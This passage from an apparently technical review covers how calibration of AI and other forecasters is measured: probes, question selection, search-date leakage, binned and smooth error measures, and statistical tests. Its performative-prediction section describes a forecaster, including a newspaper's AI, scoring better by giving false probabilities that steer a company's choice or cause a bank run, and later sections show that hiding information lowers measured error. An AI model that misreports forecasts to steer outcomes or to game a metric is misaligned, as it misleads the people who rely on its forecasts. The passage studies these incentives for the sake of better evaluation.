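A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that uses a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict whether the model's answer is right. A probe requires access to those activations and answers already marked right or wrong. Subramani and colleagues got their most useful confidence estimates for tool calls from internal activations.

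Other classifiers use what is visible from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues trained one on 48 features of an agent's run, such as how its token probabilities changed from step to step. On Humanity's Last Exam, the classifier's calibration error was 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence. But it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure only 64% of the time, compared with 61% for stated confidence. It had mostly learned how rarely agents succeed on these questions, which is useful but may not carry over to tasks with a different success rate. However, a version trained on several data sets had the lowest calibration error on a benchmark outside its training data, so some of what these classifiers learn transfers.

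### Wording and timing

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested whether confidence stays the same when only the wording changes and shifts when the meaning changes. Across five methods of estimating confidence and nine models, they found that well-calibrated methods often failed one of these tests. A simulation in the paper shows how this can happen. An estimator that reports only the difficulty of each question, ignoring the answer, has a calibration error of 0.01 and ranks right answers above wrong ones 83% of the time, but it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question.

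If a system's confidence depends on the prompt, so does its calibration error. If a developer tries 20 prompts on the test questions and publishes the lowest error, that result is partly due to luck. The evaluator should fix the prompt in advance or report the spread of errors across several prompts.

It also matters whether the model gives its confidence before or after it reasons. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that these are probabilities of different events. If a model solves a question in six attempts out of ten, the right figure before reasoning is 60%. After reasoning, the model can examine its solution, and the right figure might be 95% for one attempt and 10% for another. The evaluator should compare confidence given beforehand with the share of attempts that succeed, and confidence given afterwards with the result of that attempt. Finlay and colleagues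 trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give both numbers, each with its own target. Its calibration error on a set of mathematics problems was about half that of the best method in which the model gives its confidence only once.

Users need a probability reported before the model answers to choose which model to send a question to, and one reported afterwards to decide whether to rely on the answer. Agents working through many steps can report a probability at any point, but that may not help much. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

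### How the choice of questions moves the result

Whoever picks the questions can greatly change a system's measured calibration error without changing the system. Suppose a system gives 80% confidence on 500 hard questions and gets 60% right, for an error of 20 points. Adding 500 trivial questions that it answers correctly with 100% confidence halves the average error to 10 points. If it instead gives 80% confidence on the trivial questions, 80% of all 1,000 answers are right and the measured error falls to zero.

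Letting the system skip questions has a similar effect. If it states 95% on 400 questions and gets 380 right, then states 70% on 600 others and gets 240 right, its calibration error is 18 points. If it skips the 600, its error is zero. An evaluator can require a probability for every question, or at least report how many the system answered. In Khaitan and colleagues' test, the model listed its own conjectures, so we can't learn from its record how it would rate problems it would not have chosen.

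Measured calibration error also depends on which side of a question the evaluator states. "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail?" are about the same event, and a forecaster who says 30% to one should say 70% to the other. Suppose that events given 70% happen 60% of the time and events given 30% happen 20% of the time, with equal numbers of each. Both groups are off by 10 points. If the evaluator rewrites the second group in the negative, those forecasts become 70% for events that happen 80% of the time. Combined with the first group, they average out to events that happen 70% of the time, so the measured error is zero. Rewriting can also hide the error of a forecaster who always says 50%. On a set like KalshiBench, where 40% of questions resolve to yes, that forecaster is off by 10 points, but reversing a random half of the questions brings the base rate to about 50% and the error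 to about zero. The Brier score is the same whichever side the evaluator states.

The Brier score depends on the mix of base rates in the question set. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227 on KalshiBench overall and 0.172 on election questions. The lower election score isn't evidence of skill at forecasting elections, because only 5 of the 24 election questions resolved to yes, and a forecaster who knew that rate and always reported it would have scored 0.165. On entertainment questions, Claude scored 0.187, better than the 0.231 the same strategy would have scored. Adding more election questions would improve Claude's average without any added skill. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which half the questions are coin-flips and half are rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin-flips scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows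 only the 5% rate for the rare events, but has cut the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, does better, at about 0.099.

One event can also supply many questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals and a separate question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another, better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Because 20% of the favourites win and none of the others do, this forecaster has a calibration error of about one percentage point. Its Brier score is still better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099. The 100 questions all depend on a single outcome, so a forecaster would need many more papal elections to show that its 10% was right.

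Less obvious links between questions also distort scores. Many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster in 2024 who assumed one winner would have had roughly an even chance of an outstanding score on all of them, while an honest forecaster who averaged over both possibilities would have looked mediocre.

### Testing on events that have already happened

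Waiting for outcomes takes months, so researchers often test forecasters on past events and try to limit them to information from before the outcome. Sometimes a forecaster can still infer the answer from the fact that the question has already been settled. Paleka and colleagues give the example of "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", which someone might have asked in 2021. A forecaster that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set, and at least 10% in another, had outcomes that could be inferred this way. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

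Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different flaw, because newspapers report what happened more than what didn't. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers got more than 80% of one such set right. One of its questions, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

AI systems that search the web can find the answers to questions that have already been settled. Search engines let users exclude pages after a certain date, but *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that these filters often let later information through. The study covered 393 settled questions, with Google's filter set to the day each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the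 figure was 55%. Some pages carried an old date but had been updated since, some old articles had a sidebar with current headlines, and other pages displayed the wrong date. A page could also reveal an answer by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that there hadn't been one.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks improved forecasts, using 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 0.108 with leaking pages. The difference overstates the effect on a typical test, since every question had a leak and the model saw only leaking pages. The same model also decided which pages leaked. But a leak improves every measure, because a forecaster that has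 read the answer can report a probability close to 0% or 100% and be right.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four defences against leaks: a date filter, a language model that checks the search results, date limits on other tools, and a block on the sites that settle the questions. None of these changes how the search engine ranks old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", limiting results to before 2020, and still got pages about American politics, although the date had no such association until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Searching a stored copy of the web from the right date avoids pages that were updated later, but a modern ranking can still give hints about what happened afterwards.

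A model may also have learned the outcome in training. KalshiBench guards against this by using only questions that resolved after 1 October 2025, but two of its five models have a stated knowledge cutoff in that same month. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, because developers publish these dates as guidance for users and do not guarantee them. Asking about events that are still undecided is slower but rules out all of these leaks.

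### When the forecast affects the outcome

Some forecasters can influence the outcomes they forecast. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, closed an earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), the words were part of an $84,000 market on Kalshi and Polymarket about what people would say on the call. KalshiBench includes 19 questions about what someone will mention. Its five models could not influence the outcomes of those questions, but an agent asked whether it will finish its own task by Friday can, like Armstrong, affect the result.

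A forecaster can also influence events just by giving advice. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), a company runs whichever of two marketing campaigns has the higher forecast probability of success. Campaign A would succeed with probability 50%, and campaign B with probability 25%. If the forecaster reports this truthfully, the company runs A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster says 20% for A and 25% for B, the company runs B, and the expected score improves to 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.19 (lower is better). The forecaster has improved its score by steering the company towards the more predictable campaign, and has halved the company's chance of success. A calibration measure would not detect the false forecast for A, because A is never run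 and B succeeds 25% of the time, as forecast.

Public forecasts can also cause the event they predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a run on a bank, which readers then use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's formula, if the AI publishes p, the probability of a run becomes p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are honest in the sense that they are still correct after publication. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Publishing 100% does better than any of them, because the probability of a run is then about 95% and the expected score is 0.054. A calibration measure would penalise the 100% forecast, but it would treat the three honest forecasts as equally good, even though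 a run is unlikely if the AI publishes 10% and likely if it publishes 90%.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. This assumes the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper rules can reward manipulation when this assumption fails, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoid it in a model of yes/no events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more broadly that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is 0% or 100%.

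When a forecaster can influence the outcome, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability depends on how strong that influence is. For the Brier score and a yes/no event, if changing the forecast by one percentage point moves the true probability by at most 0.2 points, the gap is at most 10 points. Oesterheld and colleagues show that other proper rules can make this gap as small as desired for yes/no events, but those rules are hard to use because they reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can reduce the error below a level that grows with the forecaster's influence.

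Training can also avoid the incentive if the forecaster learns only to match the outcomes that followed its last forecast, and never compares what different forecasts would bring about. Under suitable conditions, it then settles on an honest forecast. Its starting point determines which honest forecast it reaches, so it doesn't choose between a safe bank and a ruined one to improve its score.

Boeken and colleagues prove a further impossibility result for forecasts that influence decisions, and offer two ways around it. One is to score the forecaster on how well the decision turns out. In the marketing example, truthful forecasts would then earn an average of 0.5 successes and the lie only 0.25. This score alone doesn't reward exact probabilities, since saying 90% for campaign A would lead to the same decision as saying 50%. Adding a small proper score does reward them, as long as it is too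 small to make the forecaster favor the worse campaign.

The other solution is to score only the gap between the forecast and how often the event happens, estimated from repeated cases. This removes the advantage of predictable events, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the company to campaign B. But the forecaster still isn't penalized for the false forecast for A, because that forecast goes untested. To test it, the company would sometimes have to run the campaign with the lower forecast and accept any resulting loss.

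## Computing a calibration error

### The binned formula

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses a reliability diagram into one number. It averages the gaps between the points and the diagonal, weighting each bin by its share of the n cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / n) × |observed frequency − average report|

The table works through 1,000 invented forecasts. Gaps are in percentage points.

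| Reports | Cases | Average report | Events | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 400 | 8% | 40 | 10% | 2 | 0.8 |
| 20–40% | 150 | 30% | 51 | 34% | 4 | 0.6 |
| 40–60% | 50 | 50% | 32 | 64% | 14 | 0.7 |
| 60–80% | 150 | 70% | 93 | 62% | 8 | 1.2 |
| 80–100% | 250 | 92% | 210 | 84% | 8 | 2.0 |

The last column adds up to 5.3 points, so the ECE is 0.053. This forecaster is overconfident, because events it calls unlikely happen more often than it predicts and events it calls likely happen less often. The ECE doesn't depend on the direction of the gaps, so an underconfident forecaster with gaps of the same size would get the same score.

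Other summaries of the same five gaps give very different numbers. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines a plain calibration error as the sum of the gaps, which is 36 points here. It also defines the maximum calibration error, the largest single gap, for applications that need to avoid large errors. Here that is 14 points, but it comes from the bin with the fewest cases. If the event had a 50% chance in those 50 cases, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) weights each bin by its width instead of its number of cases, which gives about 7.2 points.

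The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared gap, using the same weights as the ECE. Here it is 6.3 points. Squaring gives large gaps more influence, so this figure can never be lower than the ECE if both use the same gaps and weights, which provides a quick check on published results. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.317 and a root mean square error of 0.071 for one version of the model Gemma2-2B. These figures must come from different gaps or different weights, so comparing them doesn't show whether the model's errors are large and rare or small and common.

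For a classifier with several classes, the usual ECE covers only the top answer. The static calibration error computes a binned error for every class and averages the results, and the adaptive version does the same with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. Averaging over many classes can make the error look small even when the classifier is bad. With 1,000 classes, the average can't exceed 0.002, because each prediction's probabilities add up to 1 and only one label is right.

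### Choosing the bins

Wide bins can hide miscalibration because reports that are too high and reports that are too low cancel out within a bin, as in the earlier example of questions rewritten in the negative. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this cancellation, along with sampling noise, as one of two errors in any binned estimate. Splitting a bin can expose errors that had cancelled out, and it can never lower the measured ECE. With a single bin, the ECE measures only the gap between the average report and the base rate.

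Equal-width bins are easy to read but may leave some bins nearly empty, as *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) points out. Equal-size bins avoid this because each holds the same number of cases, but they don't suit stated confidence. If a model writes 95% for more than half its answers, ten equal-size bins would have to split identical reports arbitrarily. When a forecaster uses only a few values, it is better to give each value its own bin. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, recommend this for Finnish rain forecasts that are all multiples of 10%.

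Some methods set the number of bins from the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses one called ECESweep, which keeps adding bins as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. This works well if events are more frequent when the reported probability is higher, but otherwise the method may stop at very few bins, which hide the forecaster's errors. Changing the number of bins can reverse which of two models looks better calibrated. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues warn that this choice also lets an analyst fudge the result, on purpose or by accident.

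### Why the error jumps

In the earlier example of rain every second day, a forecaster that always says 50% has an ECE of zero. If it instead says 50.1% before wet days and 49.9% before dry ones, the ECE rises to 0.499, because it rains on every day with the higher forecast and on none with the lower one. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example and shows that binning doesn't fix the problem. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the error is zero, but an even number puts a boundary between them at 50% and the error is almost 0.5.

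The jump reflects a real difference, since the new reports separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, which anyone who takes them at face value misses. But rounding or a slightly different version of the software could also change a report by a tenth of a point, and an evaluator would not want that to turn a perfect score into a terrible one. Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, work out mathematically where all such jumps occur.

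### The noise floor

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster almost never has an ECE of zero, because observed frequencies vary by chance. If each of the k cases in a bin has probability p, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k), and it differs from p by about 0.8 times that on average. These differences don't cancel across bins, because the ECE takes their absolute values. Forecaster A from the earlier example has an expected ECE of about 0.032, even though it reports the true probability in all 1,000 cases.

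This floor rises with the number of bins. If a calibrated forecaster's 1,000 reports are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, its ECE averages about 0.02 with 5 equal-width bins, 0.04 with 20 and 0.10 with 100. If every case has its own bin, it averages 0.33. Quadrupling the number of bins doubles the floor, and quadrupling the number of cases halves it. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), the required sample size grows with the number of bins divided by the square of the acceptable error. Lowering the floor to 0.01 with ten bins takes about 10,000 cases. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that more data won't help if the evaluator keeps narrowing the bins so that the number of cases in each one never grows.

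An evaluator can find the floor for any set of reports by simulation:

1. Keep the reports and discard the real outcomes.
2. For each case, draw an artificial outcome that is 1 with exactly the reported probability.
3. Compute the ECE with the same bins as before.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and compare the real ECE with the simulated ones.

For the forecasts in the table, the simulated ECE would average about 0.02 and rarely exceed 0.035, so the measured 0.053 is good evidence of miscalibration. But subtracting 0.02 from it would overcorrect, because noise adds less to the absolute size of a gap when the true gap is large.

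Bootstrapping estimates how much the calibration error varies by repeatedly drawing cases at random from the real data, with replacement, and recomputing the error each time. Müller and colleagues used 1,000 such draws to put 95% intervals around their calibration results. Resampling adds more chance variation to the noise already in the data, so for a calibrated forecaster the resampled ECE averages about 1.4 times the original noise floor. An interval entirely above zero is therefore not evidence of miscalibration.

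Squared gaps are easier to correct. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance due to chance, which the evaluator can estimate and subtract. In the table, the weighted average of the squared gaps is 39.4 square points, and chance accounts for about 9.2 of them. Subtracting that 9.2 before taking the square root lowers the root mean square error from 6.3 points to 5.5.

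*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted model of how often events happen at each reported probability. To estimate the average absolute gap, the model only has to be right about whether events happen more or less often than reported. The evaluator can then average the forecast errors (outcome minus reported probability) in separate data, keeping each error's sign where the model's rate is above the reported probability and flipping it where the rate is below. A calibrated forecaster scores zero on average. Where the model is wrong about the direction, the estimate comes out too low, but only slightly if the forecaster is nearly calibrated there.

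No method can estimate the ECE reliably if reports never repeat, for the same reason that none can estimate Calibration Decision Loss. As a consequence, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that any recalibration procedure that guarantees a low ECE, whatever the data, must usually produce a model that outputs a limited number of distinct values. That excludes smooth curves such as logistic regression.

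### Measures that change smoothly

Błasiok and colleagues define a forecaster's distance to calibration as the smallest average change to its reports that would make them calibrated. The forecaster that predicts 50.1% and 49.9% is 0.001 away, because changing every report to 50% would make it calibrated. One that always predicts 60% for an event that happens half the time is 0.10 away.

Reports and outcomes alone don't always determine this distance. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to 60 cases and 60% to another 60, and the event happens in 30 cases of each group. Changing every report to 50% would make the forecaster calibrated, with an average change of 10 points. A smaller change may also be possible, in which only twenty reports move to 50%. Ten are for cases in the 40% group in which the event happened, and ten are for cases in the 60% group in which it didn't. The 40%, 60% and 50% groups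 then have 20 events in 50 cases, 30 in 50 and 10 in 20, which match their reports. The average change over all 120 cases is only 1.7 points, but the forecaster could have made it only if something had distinguished those twenty cases beforehand. Błasiok and colleagues call the smallest distance consistent with the reports and outcomes the lower distance, and the largest the upper distance. They prove that no measure based only on reports and outcomes can always distinguish a true distance from one near its square, so 0.1 may be indistinguishable from around 0.01.

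The smooth calibration error stays within a factor of two of the lower distance. To compute it, multiply each forecast error (outcome minus report) by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the report, and average the results. The smooth calibration error is the largest average that any permitted choice of weights can produce:

smooth calibration error = max over w of the average of w(report) × (outcome − report)

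The weights on two reports may differ by no more than the reports themselves do. Without this restriction, the best choice would be a weight of 1 wherever events happen more often than reported and −1 wherever they happen less often, which gives the ECE. The restriction forces reports of 49.9% and 50.1% to have almost the same weight, so their opposite errors nearly cancel.

Kernel calibration error multiplies the forecast errors of each pair of cases and weights the product by a kernel, a function that gives more weight to pairs with similar reports. It then averages over all pairs and takes the square root. Errors in the same direction at nearby reports raise the total, while errors in opposite directions lower it. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with the distance between reports, yields a measure tied to the lower distance. The bell-shaped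 Gaussian kernel doesn't, because it can give far too small an error to a forecaster that is poorly calibrated.

Błasiok and Nakkiran propose smooth ECE, which replaces the bins with a moving average. At each point on the probability scale, it averages the forecast errors of nearby reports under a bell curve of width σ, then adds up the absolute values along the scale. A wider curve gives a smaller error, so the error equals the width at exactly one value of σ, and that value is the smooth ECE. The user has nothing to tune. Their package, relplot, also draws the matching reliability diagram as a curve. The measure's name is easily confused with others. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a different smooth ECE, with a fixed width of 0.01. It also abbreviates the smooth calibration error as SCE, which Huang and colleagues use for the static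 calibration error.

These measures give similar results in simple cases but very different results in others, as the examples of three forecasters show. In each example, the event happens half the time overall, and the figures ignore sampling noise.

| Forecaster | ECE | Distance to calibration | Smooth calibration error | Smooth ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 60% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
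| Says 50.1% before every event, 49.9% otherwise | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Says 40% or 60%, with no difference in frequency | 0.10 | 0.017 to 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

A smooth ECE of 0.02 and a smooth calibration error of 0.0005 can thus describe the same forecaster. The next table gives the proven limits in terms of the lower distance, d, and roughly how many computing steps are needed for an accuracy of ε. Most of the running times come from *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024). Interval calibration error is the smallest sum of binned ECE and bin width over all possible sets of bins. The two-bin average, from Hartline and colleagues, splits the reports at a cut-off, adds the absolute total errors on the two sides and divides by the number of cases. It then averages the results over all possible cut-offs.

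| Measure | Proven limits | Steps for accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|
| Lower distance | d | 1/ε⁴ |
| Smooth calibration error | d/2 to 2d | 1/ε² |
| Two-bin average | ⅔ to 6 times the smooth calibration error | 1/ε² |
| Laplace kernel error | a multiple of d to a multiple of √d | 1/ε⁴ by comparing all pairs |
| Smooth ECE | d/2 to 2√d | 1/ε³ |
| Interval calibration error | d to 4√d | 1/ε⁵ |

Computing time is seldom an obstacle for test sets of the usual size. Comparing all pairs of 10,000 cases takes about 100 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. Anyone who prefers ordinary bins can add the width of the widest bin to the ECE, as Błasiok and colleagues suggest, to get an upper limit on the distance to calibration. With the five bins in the first table, that limit is 0.253, which is too high to be very helpful. Narrower bins would reduce the added width but make the ECE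 noisier.

### Testing whether a forecaster is calibrated

A statistical test checks whether the data are compatible with perfect calibration. Hu and colleagues require a test to be right at least two thirds of the time, both when the forecaster is calibrated and when its lower distance to calibration is at least ε. They prove that no test can do this with n cases if ε is much smaller than 1/√n. The proof relies on the difficulty of distinguishing two coins whose chances of heads differ slightly. For example, if a system always outputs 55%, an evaluator has to decide whether the event happens 55% or 50% of the time. Distinguishing two rates that differ by ε takes a number of cases proportional to 1/ε². With the usual 5% false alarm rate and 80% chance of detection, detecting a 5-point error takes about 800 cases, and detecting a 1-point error takes about 20,000.

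1/√n is about 0.03 for 1,000 cases and about 0.06 for the 300 questions of KalshiBench. A system that passes a test on so few questions may still be off by several percentage points.

Tests based on the smooth calibration error or on Hartline and colleagues' two-bin approach reach this limit to within a constant factor. The two-bin test runs in time proportional to n. Testing whether an interval calibration error or a smooth ECE exceeds ε takes more data, on the order of 1/ε^2.5 cases, which at ε = 0.01 is ten times as many as 1/ε², ignoring constants. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no finite sample is enough for the unbinned ECE unless the true frequencies vary smoothly with the reports.

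Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend a test that needs no bins. They sort the cases by reported probability and plot a running total of outcome minus report, divided by n. For a calibrated forecaster, the total fluctuates around zero. It rises where events happen more often than reported and falls where they happen less often, so the slope of the graph shows the miscalibration. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the total's greatest distance from zero, and the Kuiper statistic is the difference between its highest and lowest points.

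For the forecasts in the first table, the running total rises to 0.021 by the end of the third bin and then falls to −0.011, a range of 0.032. Dividing this range by √(Σ report × (1 − report))/n, about 0.011 here, gives 2.9. A calibrated forecaster would average 1.6 in a large sample and would reach 2.9 less than 2% of the time. The method assumes that all reports are different. When many are identical, their order is arbitrary, so it is safer to read the total only at the end of each group of identical reports.

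### Errors that matter for decisions

Smooth measures of calibration error can be low even when the forecasts lead to bad decisions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 49.9% chance of rain before wet days and 50.1% before dry ones. These forecasts are only 0.001 from calibration, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% is wrong every day. Rossellini and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a measure should be testable, meaning that a finite sample gives a good estimate of it, and actionable, meaning that a low value limits how much users lose.

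Cutoff calibration error is the largest average error that any interval of reports contributes, where an interval might be 30–45% or everything above 80%. For the misleading rain forecasts it is about 0.25. On a finite sample with distinct reports, it equals the range of the running total, so it can be computed without choosing bins. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a user who acts above a threshold loses at most twice this error compared with the best rule that acts only above some cutoff. For the first table, that limit would be about 0.064 if the true error were 0.032.

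The sampling guarantee is less useful in practice than its 1/√n rate suggests. Rossellini and colleagues' formula requires about 200,000 cases for 95% certainty that an estimate is within 0.05 of the true value, although the estimate's actual error is usually far smaller. Two common recalibration methods also differ in the cutoff error they leave. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the outcomes, brings the cutoff error towards zero as data grow. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, can leave a fixed error even with unlimited data, because the true relationship may have another shape.

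Bairaktari and colleagues object that this guarantee covers only users who reinterpret the forecasts in a consistent direction. In their experiments, the cutoff error stopped tracking users' losses when the best reinterpretation didn't rise steadily with the report. Their own measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, covers every reinterpretation. It is the version of Calibration Decision Loss for users who round, mentioned earlier. It randomly rounds each report up or down to a multiple of 1/m, keeping the average unchanged. With m = 4, a report of 33% becomes 25% about two thirds of the time and 50% otherwise. The measure then estimates the loss of the worst-affected user, ignoring errors small enough for the rounding to explain, and chooses m so that the loss and 1/m are roughly equal. For users who round in the same way, swap regret is at most four times the result.

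The estimation error of this measure shrinks as 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, and Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure with the same guarantee can do better. Binned ECE also offers the guarantee if users round their reports to the bins, but its error shrinks only as 1/∛n. With a million cases, the two errors are 0.001 and 0.01, before constants. The smooth calibration error is easy to estimate, but only its square root limits users' losses, so a value of 0.01 may accompany losses of around 0.1. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and proves that it is both testable and actionable. A drawback of the guarantee for soft-binned loss is that two patients with the same 33% risk may get different treatment because their risks were rounded in different directions. Always rounding down avoids this and keeps the guarantee, but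 it brings back the jumps.

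## How hiding information lowers the measured error

### The two forecasters' scores

Even a calibrated forecaster gets a positive ECE by chance, and can reduce this error by using fewer different probabilities. Forecasters A and B from the earlier example show how large the effect is. Both are calibrated over the same 1,000 cases, but A reports each case's true probability, from 5% to 95%, while B always reports 50%.

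With ten equal-width bins, each of A's ten values falls in its own bin of about 100 cases. In the 45% bin, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(0.45 × 0.55/100), or 5.0 percentage points, and the average gap is about 0.8 times that, or 4.0 points. The average gap is 3.8 points at 35%, 3.5 at 25%, 2.8 at 15% and 1.7 at 5%, and the five bins above 50% have the same gaps in reverse order. Each bin holds about a tenth of the cases, so A's expected ECE is the simple average of the ten gaps, about 0.032.

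All of B's 1,000 cases share one bin. The observed frequency there has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so B's expected ECE is about 0.013. This is less than half of A's, even though A outputs the true probability for every case and B gives the user no information about any particular case.

A forecaster can also hide only some of the information, by merging some of A's values and reporting the average of each merged group. The forecaster is still calibrated, and its measured error falls with every merger. The last column of the table shows what the earlier user with the 80% threshold would earn over the 1,000 cases.

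| Probabilities used | Cases per value | Expected ECE | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 15%, 25% … 95% | 100 | 0.032 | 100 |
| 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 200 | 0.023 | 100 |
| 25%, 75% | 500 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0 |

Merging into five values does not harm this user, because 85% and 95% are both above the threshold. A user with a threshold of 90% would be worse off, because only the cases at 95% were worth acting on and the merged report gives no way to tell them from those at 85%.

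Even a miscalibrated constant forecaster can have a lower measured ECE than A. For example, one that always outputs 53% for events that happen half the time has an expected ECE of about 0.030.

### Without bins

Hartline and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and the evaluator uses no bins. A truthful forecaster almost never repeats a report, so the calculation compares each report with a single outcome, which is 0 or 1. Every gap is at least 1/3, and the average gap is about 0.48, however many cases there are. A forecaster that always says 50% has an expected error of about 0.4/√T for T cases, which is 0.013 for 1,000 cases and 0.004 for 10,000.

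Hartline and colleagues point out that a constant forecast slightly above 50% also has a lower ECE than the truthful forecast here. Even a very wrong constant can do this. A forecaster that always predicts 80% has an ECE of about 0.30, below the truthful forecaster's minimum of 1/3.

### Why pooling never raises the error

These examples follow from a general result. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for every possible set of outcomes, replacing each report with the average report never raises the ECE, the binned ECE with fixed bins, the smooth calibration error or the lower distance to calibration. The forecaster needs only its own average report to do this, not the base rate.

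Hiding information can lower binned ECE because gaps in opposite directions cancel when all the cases share a bin. The 1,000 invented forecasts used earlier had an ECE of 0.053. Events happened more often than reported in the three lowest bins, which contributed 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 percentage points, and less often than reported in the two highest, which contributed 1.2 and 2.0. ECE ignores the directions and adds these up to 5.3 points. If the forecaster had given its average report of 43.7% every time, the error would have been its difference from the observed frequency of 42.6%, which is 1.1 points. This equals the sum of the five contributions with their signs kept. The ECE would have fallen by about four fifths without any new information in the forecasts.

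The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so pooling can't raise the total. The two are equal only if no two gaps have opposite signs. When a sample has exactly 100 cases at each of A's ten values, A's average report is exactly 50%, so B's ECE can't be higher than A's, and it is lower in more than 99% of such samples.

Measures that change smoothly have the same weakness. The smooth calibration error allows a weight of 1 for every case, or −1 for every case, so it is never smaller than the gap between the average report and the observed frequency. For a constant forecaster, it equals that gap. The distance to calibration has the same lower bound. Calibrated reports must average to the observed frequency, so making any forecaster calibrated means changing its reports by at least that gap on average, and a constant forecaster's reports need to change by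 no more than that.

Hartline and colleagues give an example with two events, whose true probabilities are 25% and 75%. If both events happen or neither does, the smooth calibration error is 0.5 for a truthful forecaster and for one that predicts 50% for each event. If exactly one happens, the constant forecaster's error is zero, while the truthful forecaster's is 0.06 or 0.19, depending on which event happened. On average, the truthful forecaster's error is 0.234 and the constant forecaster's is 0.188.

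Continuity means that a small change in the reports makes only a small change in the error. This rules out the sudden jumps described earlier, but A's reports differ from B's by 25 points per case on average, and the error can fall gradually over that distance. According to Hartline and colleagues, the smooth calibration error is approximately truthful in the batch setting, meaning that honest reports have an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Honest reports can therefore still have a higher expected error than dishonest ones, but not by as large a factor as when the error is measured without bins.

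### How this happens without intent

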